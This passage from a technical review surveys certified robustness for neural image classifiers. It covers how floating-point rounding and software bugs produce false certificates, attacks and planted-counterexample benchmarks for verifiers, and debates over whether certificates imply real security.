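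An error of this kind can make a proved bound fail for the program that runs, even if the proof is valid in real arithmetic. Suppose a classifier with one input x computes (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.5 and outputs A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. In real arithmetic the score is x − 0.5, so the certified radius at x = 2 is 1.5. In float32 the score at x = 2 is also 1.5, but at x = 1 the addition rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 and the score is −0.5. The program outputs B at a distance of 1, which is inside the certified radius.

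Here the rounding happens when the network runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes this rounding from rounding in the certifier's calculation, which can make the radius too large even for a network that runs in exact arithmetic.

### Attacks on verifiers

A complete verifier can certify an input right up to its adversarial distance, which leaves no margin for even a small error. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to attack MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Their two small convolutional networks had certified accuracies of 94.63% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and 44.73% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

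For each test image, Jia and Rinard reduced the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove the image safe. They then used the verifier to find the permitted perturbation that brought the network closest to a different answer. Finally, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, while keeping the total perturbation within the permitted limit, until rounding errors changed the network's answer.

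They tried 32 images from each dataset on five standard implementations of the same networks and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On CIFAR-10, Winograd convolution, a fast GPU method, gave a different answer from the certified one for 25 of the 32 images, while another GPU method did so for only six. The violations occurred on the darkened images, not the original test images.

Looser verifiers are harder to exploit in this way. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. To get a false certificate from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to construct a network whose two final scores are the output of one neuron and the constant 0.0000001. In exact arithmetic the neuron always outputs zero, so the constant is the higher score and CROWN certifies the input. When the network runs, rounding errors can push the neuron's output above the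 constant, and Jia and Rinard found inputs that caused this on all five implementations. An attacker could multiply both scores by ten million to make them look ordinary.

Other researchers have hidden backdoors in rounding errors. Murray writes that Zombori and colleagues built networks with trigger inputs for which a complete verifier wrongly reports robustness. Szász and colleagues built networks whose trigger is a feature of the computing environment, such as the order in which it adds numbers. Order can change the answer of the classifier at the start of this section. If a program adds 16,777,216 and −16,777,216 first, rounding does not remove the 1, and the answer at x = 1 is A.

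### Violations on unaltered test images

In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found violations of computed bounds without altering the test images or the trained networks. Their attack moves from the image towards the decision boundary and then, if necessary, tries neighbouring floating-point numbers until one changes the classifier's answer within the computed radius. For networks, they measured the length of a successful perturbation and tested whether the verifier would certify exactly that radius. The table gives their results on handwritten digits, with distances in ℓ2.

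| Classifier | Certificate | Images with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one for each of 45 pairs of digits | Exact formula | Up to 23.24% per classifier |
| Network with one hidden neuron, digits 0 and 1 | β-CROWN | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | Mixed-integer program | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, hidden weights kept positive | Mixed-integer program | 5,108 of 8,406 (60.8%) |

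The radii in the linear case were only slightly too large. For one image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial perturbation measured 333.6087764918924. A violation this small has no practical effect on security, but it contradicts a guarantee that allows no exceptions.

The high rates also depend on how the attacker measures the perturbation. Ordinary software rounds the length too, so a perturbation slightly longer than the radius can appear to be within it. When Jin and colleagues required a proved upper bound on the length to be within the radius, the highest rate for the linear digit classifiers fell from 23.24% to 0.16%, or about three images. Only 11 of the 45 classifiers still had violations. The researchers did not apply this stricter test to the networks, so some of the network violations in the table may come from perturbations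 slightly longer than the radius.

Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a safe way to correct for rounding error, because no fixed amount works for every classifier. Jin and colleagues construct a linear classifier for which the rounding error in the radius reaches about 1,000. The example is extreme, with weights and inputs that give radii above 10¹⁶, so the error is still less than one part in a trillion of the radius. It doesn't show that large relative errors are common.

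Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothed classifiers and report success rates of up to 21.11%. These figures are weak evidence of rounding errors. The rate fell from 21.11% for certificates based on 100 votes to 4.79% with 10,000 votes, and more votes reduce sampling error but not rounding error. The attack also tested up to 1,000 perturbations per image, which gave random variation in the votes many chances to change the answer. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the success rate relates to the failures that a probabilistic certificate permits.

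### A Lipschitz constant of zero

The margin-and-Lipschitz certificate is much simpler to calculate, but its software can also fail. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published program for GloRo, the training method of Leino and colleagues. They found a network with two weights for which the program computes a Lipschitz constant of 0.

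The network takes one number x and outputs the scores wx and −wx, where w is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that float32 stores at full precision. The difference between the scores is 2wx, so its Lipschitz constant is 2w, or about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸. The program computes 0 instead, probably because calculating a norm normally involves squaring, and the square of a number this small rounds to zero in float32. It therefore certifies every input at every radius, although the network's answer changes at x = 0.

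Tobler and colleagues also found two programming errors in the same software:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector at each step of its norm calculation. For layers with small weights, this makes the Lipschitz constant too small. Tobler and colleagues exploited the error in an ordinary digit classifier by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves the answers essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, but attacks within that budget succeeded on 8,682 of the certified test images.
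- When all the scores are equal, the program certifies the input at any radius, although an arbitrarily small change can break the tie.

The program's algorithm can also make the constant too small. It estimates each layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix, and measures how much W stretches the result. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. For the matrix diag(2, 1), a starting vector of (0, 1) gives 1 however many steps are run, although the norm is 2.

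### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks mathematically that a program meets its specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies an output, no input within the budget gets a different answer. The program calculates with exact fractions and rounds only where it can track the error.

It also replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than its spectral norm. For diag(2, 1), the spectral norm is 2 and the Frobenius norm is √5, or about 2.236. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives diag(4, 1) and squares the spectral norm. The new Frobenius norm is √17, and its square root gives a bound of about 2.031. A second round gives about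 2.001. Every round gives a valid upper bound, so the program can stop after any of them.

For the two-weight network, the verified program returns a Lipschitz constant of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is safe but about 3 × 10²⁶ times too large. The excess comes from the square-root routine, which starts at 1 and roughly halves its estimate until the change falls below 10⁻¹¹. At x = 1 the true safe radius is 1, but with this constant the program certifies a radius of only about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

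On realistic networks the verified bounds are much tighter. The verified program certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the GloRo program. The difference was 0.05 points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10. The main drawback was that computing the constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. Each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

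This proof still assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. Murray tested whether the slack in a global Lipschitz bound covers the network's rounding errors. He found 30 counterexamples for each of Tobler and colleagues' three image classifiers before stopping the search. They lie at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below any budget that matters for images. At the usual budgets, Murray found no violation on any certified test image.

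Someone who controls the weights can produce much worse violations. Murray added a million to every output of the MNIST network's last hidden layer and changed the final layer to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and they don't affect the Lipschitz constants. But near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys much of the detail in the original values.

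The alteration lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verified program certified 9,549 test images at a budget of 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images. Each counterexample is a pair of images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The search may have missed some violations.

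### Allowing for rounding in the network

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this problem. In the one-input classifier above, the float32 score jumps from −0.5 to 1.5 as x passes 1, however small the step, so the program has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps the constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. An input has a certificate at budget ε if, for every rival class,

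**computed margin − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0**

L is the Lipschitz constant of the score difference, E₁ is an upper bound on the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ is an upper bound on that error at every input within ε of the original. The exact margin at the original input is at least the computed margin minus E₁. Moving the input by up to ε lowers the exact margin by at most Lε, and rounding can put the computed margin at the new input at most E₂ below the exact one.

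In the one-input example at x = 2 with ε = 1, the margin is 1.5 and L is 1, so the margin exceeds Lε by 0.5. Rounding can change each score by up to 1, so E₁ + E₂ is 2, which is more than 0.5, and the check correctly does not certify the input.

For a deep network, the program bounds the rounding error layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by slightly more than its spectral norm, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The program also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

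A second version of the check runs the network in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, and measures the actual rounding error at the original input. It also uses the measured sizes of the intermediate values to tighten the bound for the surrounding inputs. The table shows both versions' certified accuracy in percent. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and the EMNIST datasets contain handwritten letters and digits.

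| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Assuming exact arithmetic | With rounding bound | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

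The loss is large only on CIFAR-10, where rounding takes up a larger part of the margin. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while the term Lε grows with the perturbation budget ε. The norm of the CIFAR-10 inputs is about 200 times the budget, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 one.

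The new check rejected all the false certificates Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the usual budgets on the altered networks. It also calculates spectral norms in float64 with a proved error bound, which took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network instead of many hours. Certifying an input took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it has no formal proof. The theory also assumes that every operation rounds in the standard way, and some accelerators and combined operations do not. Tobler and colleagues' program has a formal proof but ignores rounding in the network.

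### Outward rounding and other repairs

Rounded interval arithmetic replaces every number with a range, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. With three decimal digits, 1/3 becomes the range from 0.333 to 0.334. A certifier that calculates this way returns the lower end of the range for the radius, so its own rounding cannot make the radius too large. Jin and colleagues tested this on random linear classifiers, where it reduced the attack's success rate from as much as 50% to zero. They leave tests on networks to future work.

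A verifier can also widen its ranges to cover rounding in the network, but the extra width accumulates. ERAN, a verifier based on linear bounds, allows for rounding in every product in its analysis. Murray compared it with the Lipschitz check on five image datasets, using a version of ERAN that undercounts float32 rounding. Even so, ERAN's certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.54% to 0.69% on the 47-class letters, though it fell very little on MNIST. ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

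Both methods keep all their certificates if the network runs in float64, but every number takes twice as much memory as in float32. In float16, which keeps 11 significant binary digits, neither method certified any input.

Jia and Rinard consider exact mixed-integer solvers but expect them to be too slow. The solvers' answers would also hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Another option is to restrict weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid. If the grid spacing is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest grid point removes the error. Networks whose values are all 1 or −1 are an extreme case. The designer then has to train a network that works well with such coarse values, which researchers have studied much less.

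Smoothed classifiers need a different repair, because the noise has limited precision. Suppose a program draws noise only in multiples of 0.001. Adding this noise to a pixel of 0.5 always gives a multiple of 0.001, but adding it to a pixel of 0.5004 never does. A base classifier could answer A for multiples of 0.001 and B for everything else. Every vote at 0.5 would then go to A, giving a large certified radius, even though a change of 0.0004 would switch every vote to B. A sound version can round the input to the same grid as the noise, so that the sums are exact, and use a certificate proved for that discrete noise. This adds little computation but requires a new proof.

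### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

Ordinary benchmarks are poor at exposing false proofs, because when one verifier reports a proof on a hard problem that no other can solve, there is nothing to check the proof against. SoundnessBench uses problems with known answers. Its developers choose a permitted perturbation and train the network to misclassify the perturbed input, while also training it to classify correctly the perturbed inputs that attacks find. The network therefore keeps a known counterexample that ordinary attacks tend to miss.

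The benchmark has 26 such networks with 206 planted counterexamples, so any claim of robustness on these 206 problems is false. It has exposed bugs in well-established verifiers. If the wrong class scores well above the correct one at the planted input, rounding in the network cannot explain the false proof, which points to an error in the verifier.

Passing the benchmark is weaker evidence. A verifier that runs out of time on all 206 problems passes because it makes no false claims. One that makes errors only on an unusual type of layer may also pass if the benchmark doesn't include that layer.

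### The competition's rules

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, tests soundness on a larger scale. The organizers deduct far more points for a wrong answer than they award for a right one, so a verifier does better to leave a problem unsolved than to guess. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input as evidence, and the organizers run it through the network. If the input does not violate the property, they treat the reported violation as the wrong answer.

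Wrong answers still occurred in 2025 and 2026. The organizers' count of false proofs is a minimum, because they can penalize a false proof only if someone finds a valid counterexample. This is why ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformers, for example, remain largely untested.

Until 2026, the organizers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region to allow for rounding, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the adversarial distance is 0.10005 and the tolerance is 0.0001. One verifier correctly proves that no perturbation of up to 0.1 changes the classifier's answer. Another returns a perturbation of 0.10005 that changes it. This counterexample is invalid because it exceeds the budget, but it earns the same credit as the proof because it is within the tolerance.

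The 2026 rule requires the input to lie within the permitted region, with no tolerance. A verifier that finds a violation at the region's edge must therefore make sure rounding does not push the saved input outside it.

### Finding the cause of a violation

When an attack seems to refute a certificate, the fault may lie in the counterexample, the arithmetic, the code or the theorem. Four checks, done in this order, can separate them:

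1. **Check the counterexample.** Save both inputs in the format that the network receives, calculate the distance between them exactly or with a proved upper bound, and run the deployed network on both again. If the distance exceeds the certified radius or the answers agree, the counterexample is invalid. For a smoothed classifier, the tester also has to repeat the vote with fresh noise.
2. **Run the network exactly.** If the two inputs get the same answer in exact arithmetic, rounding in the network caused the violation.
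3. **Recalculate the certificate exactly.** Run the certifier's own steps without rounding. If the new radius no longer covers the perturbation, rounding in the certifier was at fault.
4. **Compare the code with the theorem.** If a separately written program that follows the theorem returns a smaller radius, the original code contains an error. If it returns the same radius, the theorem is wrong or the network does not meet its assumptions.

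Most of the apparent violations on Jin and colleagues' linear digit classifiers fail the first check, because a proved upper bound on their length exceeds the radius. Murray's altered networks fail the second check, and the two-weight network fails the third because its Lipschitz constant in exact arithmetic is 2w instead of 0.

The 8,682 false certificates from the GloRo program pass the first three checks and fail the fourth. The program adds 10⁻⁹ at each step, which makes the computed Lipschitz constant too small even in exact arithmetic, so the error is in the code, not the margin-and-Lipschitz theorem. A counterexample to Dhar and colleagues' certificates could pass all four checks, because the gap is in their proof.

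Several faults can occur together, so a tester should repeat the checks after each correction. The tester also needs to record the software, hardware and number format, because Jia and Rinard's results show that the same weights and pair of images can violate a certificate on one implementation and satisfy it on another.

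## Does a valid bound show that a system is secure?

A certificate that passes all four checks proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a ball around one input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that users are likely to think it proves more than that. They fear "security theater", in which people neglect other safeguards because they believe a guarantee protects them.

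Their main objection is that the input at the centre of the ball may already have been altered. Researchers usually certify clean test images whose true labels they know, but a deployed system receives inputs from strangers, and an altered input can have a certificate too.

### Certificates for altered inputs

The linear classifier 3x₁ − 4x₂ from the first section assigns class A to (1, 0.5), which lies 0.2 from the boundary. An attacker who moves this input by 0.5 in the most damaging direction reaches (0.7, 0.9), where the score is −1.5 and the class is B. The new point lies 0.3 from the boundary, so its certified radius is larger than the original's.

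In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) produced such inputs for image classifiers. Their Shadow Attack on smoothed classifiers searches for a change that makes the base classifier choose a wrong class on 400 noisy copies of the image. A large majority for the wrong class gives a large certified radius. The attack doesn't limit the norm of the change, but it penalizes rough textures, shifts in average colour and differences between the colour channels, so the change tends to look like natural shading. One altered ImageNet photograph had a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

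The table gives mean ℓ2 radii for smoothed classifiers.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images have larger radii on average for all these classifiers, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, which may have reduced the radii.

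They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained to be certifiably robust to ℓ∞ perturbations. At a budget of 8/255, about 33% of the altered images received a wrong label with a certificate, whereas only 28% to 29% of the original images received the right label with a certificate. At 2/255, the tabulated results imply that the attack succeeded on almost half the images, although the figure in the text is roughly 15%.

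### What these certificates still prove

None of this contradicts a theorem. If two inputs get different answers, their certified balls cannot overlap, because the classifier would have to give both answers at any shared point. The distance between the inputs is therefore at least the sum of the balls' radii. In the linear example, the attacker moved the input by exactly 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

For the ImageNet photograph, the sum is 0.37. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each number by about a quarter of a brightness level. The attack's actual change may have been much larger, but many inconspicuous changes fall outside certified balls this small.

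The experiment shows that a large certified radius does not prove that a label is right or that nobody has altered the input. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because they often lie close to the decision boundary, but call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. The CIFAR-10 results show that an attacker who aims for a large radius can reverse this pattern.

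A certificate for an incoming input is still informative if the attacker's perturbation has a known maximum size. Suppose the input has a certified radius of 0.3 and no attacker can move an input by more than 0.2. The original input then lies inside the certified ball, so an attack cannot have changed the classifier's answer, though that answer may already have been wrong. The conclusion also depends on the limit of 0.2, an assumption about the attacker that no analysis of the network can confirm.

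Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker, because they show where adversarial examples cannot be. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction offers little protection against attackers who have a copy of the model and can compute the certificates themselves.

### Which changes a norm ball contains

Researchers use a norm ball to represent changes to an input that don't change its true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a certified ball can also contain changes that do change the true label. They used a network with 87% certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4.

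An automated method moved each test image towards the most similar image of a different digit, after allowing for small shifts and rotations, and stayed within the allowed perturbation. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. The network kept the original label on 96% of the 100 automated examples, but it agreed with the people's labels on only 63%. It agreed with the people's labels on 12% of the hand-edited images.

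The proof of stability is correct, but many of these images now show another digit, so the network should have changed its answer. Certified accuracy counts these errors as successes because it assumes the original label is right for every image in the ball. The problem was worse for more robust networks. On automatically generated examples that had changed people's answers at this budget, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, while five defended networks did so 8% to 27% of the time.

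A smaller ball would exclude the harmful changes, but also some harmless ones. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. No ℓ2 ball around the photograph can therefore contain the noise and exclude the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because one could use such a measure to classify any image by comparing it with labelled examples.

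For photographs, the more pressing problem is the changes that the balls leave out. The ImageNet certificates in earlier sections have ℓ2 radii of at most about 3, far below 19. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about a third of 25/255, the size at which changes can reliably fool people, according to work that Tramèr and colleagues cite.

### Rotations, word substitutions and patches

Some changes that people barely notice are large in every common norm. For example, if a black image of 28 by 28 pixels contains a full-height white vertical line one pixel wide, shifting the line sideways by one pixel changes 56 pixels by the full brightness range. This change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 7.5.

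A certificate for rotations covers a range of angles instead of a norm ball. For text, the permitted set might contain every sentence within a certain number of edits, or every sentence made by replacing words with synonyms from a list. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted substitutes, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions. That is too many to test one by one, but a proof can cover them all. The proof doesn't cover a paraphrase that reorders the sentence, and its usefulness depends on whether the listed substitutes preserve the meaning.

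Patches are the best-developed case in recent work. An attacker with a sticker can change a small square of the image in any way. A 16 by 16 pixel square covers only 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image, but the change can have an ℓ2 length of almost 28, so the usual ℓ2 certificates do not cover it.

Most certified detectors for patches hide parts of the image. The detector uses a set of masks chosen so that any permitted patch fits entirely under at least one of them. It classifies the image under each mask and raises a warning if any label differs from the label of the unmasked image. If a clean image gets its true label under every mask, the detector will catch any permitted patch on it that causes a misclassification. Under the mask that covers the patch, the clean and patched images are identical, so the patched image gets the true label. Without a mask it gets a different label, so the detector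 raises a warning.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend this proof to images that get a wrong label under some masks, as long as the classifier has low confidence in those labels. Their detector, HiCert, also warns about low-confidence answers. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, HiCert reduced the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. They accept that stricter warnings may leave fewer clean images usable. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the disadvantage of certified detection is that it often relies on a fallback, while certified recovery restores the original label.

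*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026), from the group behind HiCert, presents a recovery method for images that may already carry a patch. It assumes that each incoming image is either clean or has one patch of limited size. The image therefore differs from its clean original by at most one patch, so if no further patch could change the method's answer, that answer must match the one for the original. Earlier masking methods require every masked version to agree with the unmasked image, so they can never certify an image on which an attack has succeeded. MRCert instead looks for one mask that, once applied, keeps the answer the same under every combination of three more masks.

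Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches, which left an undefended classifier with 14.6% accuracy. With the MRCert defense, accuracy was 62.4%, and 44.2% of the images were both labeled correctly and certified. Among the images on which the attack had fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert corrected and certified 35.1%. PatchCURE, an earlier masking method, was more accurate, at 67.6%, but certified none of those images, so a user could not tell which of its corrections to trust.

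MRCert can certify a wrong label if the classifier misclassifies the clean image, and its guarantee does not cover patches larger than the assumed limit.

### Rejecting inputs with small radii

For ℓ2 perturbations, a certified detector can reject every input whose certified radius is at most the attack budget ε. This catches every attack within the budget that changes the classifier's answer. If the altered input's radius were larger than ε, its certified ball would contain the original input, so both would get the same answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* applies this rule to a CIFAR-10 network with a known Lipschitz constant, but the detector also rejects 10.5% of clean inputs at ε = 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0.

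The paper reports that this rule rejects far fewer clean inputs than thresholding the network's own certified radii does. But the two rules are identical when they use the same Lipschitz constant and factor √2, so the difference must come from how the radii were calculated.

This kind of detection does not make more inputs robust. The clean inputs that pass with the right answer are essentially those already counted in certified accuracy at ε. For the others, a possible silent error becomes a refusal, which is useful if a person or a safe fallback can take over. An attacker can also cause refusals. For example, moving an input with a radius of 1.2ε by 0.5ε can reduce its radius to 0.7ε, so the system rejects it. Only inputs with a radius above 2ε are certain to pass after any permitted change.

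*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a general version of this limit. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts a clean input, and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε of it. A second classifier can then give the right answer after any change of up to ε/2 to the clean input. It searches within ε/2 of the altered input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the first classifier's answer for that input. The search can always find the clean original, and anything else it finds lies within ε of that original, so the answer is right. The search is far too slow to use, but the proof can be used to check claims about detectors. For 12 of 14 published detectors without certificates, the reported results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known.

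On ordinary networks, the ℓ2 detection paper replaces the Lipschitz constant with a local estimate. One of its detectors rejected 99.7% of successful attacks on an ImageNet network at ε = 0.1, along with 9.4% of clean images. The proof applies only if the estimate is high enough, and checking this requires the clean original, which the defender never sees. In the researchers' tests, the condition held for 64% of the successful attacks. When they designed the attack with the detector in mind, it held for 12%, although the detector still rejected 99%.

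### The case for certificates

Defenders of certificates can accept all these limits. Unlike a list of failed attacks, a certificate rules out every attack within a stated set. Because that set is explicit, critics can see exactly what the certificate omits. The Shadow Attack, for example, could succeed only with perturbations outside the certified balls.

Cullen and colleagues accept a similar reply, that an incomplete improvement in security is still an improvement, but they expect the word "guarantee" to mislead users and discourage other precautions. They support this with argument and comparisons to privacy technology, not with a study of people who use certified systems. Their objection is stronger against describing a whole system as secure than against a statement that gives the norm, the budget and the share of inputs covered.

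### Evidence about real attacks

Laboratory results show that a certified defence can reduce attack success within the set of perturbations it covers. On clean ImageNet images, MRCert has a certified accuracy of 57.8% against any single 16-pixel patch, whereas one existing attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 14.6% on a sample of 500 images. But if the attacker can use a 32-pixel patch, MRCert's certified accuracy is only 39.5%.

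A test of whether certificates reduce real attack success would have to let attackers choose their own methods. Skilled attackers would target two systems for the same task, one with a certified defence and the other with the best uncertified defence of similar ordinary accuracy and computing requirements. They would know how both defences work and could use rotations, larger patches or anything else available to a real attacker. The testers would count harmful decisions, forced refusals and rejections of legitimate inputs. Fewer harmful decisions at a similar rate of refusals would support the certified system. If attackers succeeded as often as before by using changes outside the certified set, the certificate would have added no practical security.

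None of the papers in this section reports such a trial in a deployed system. Cullen and colleagues say certification research is still at a low technology readiness level.
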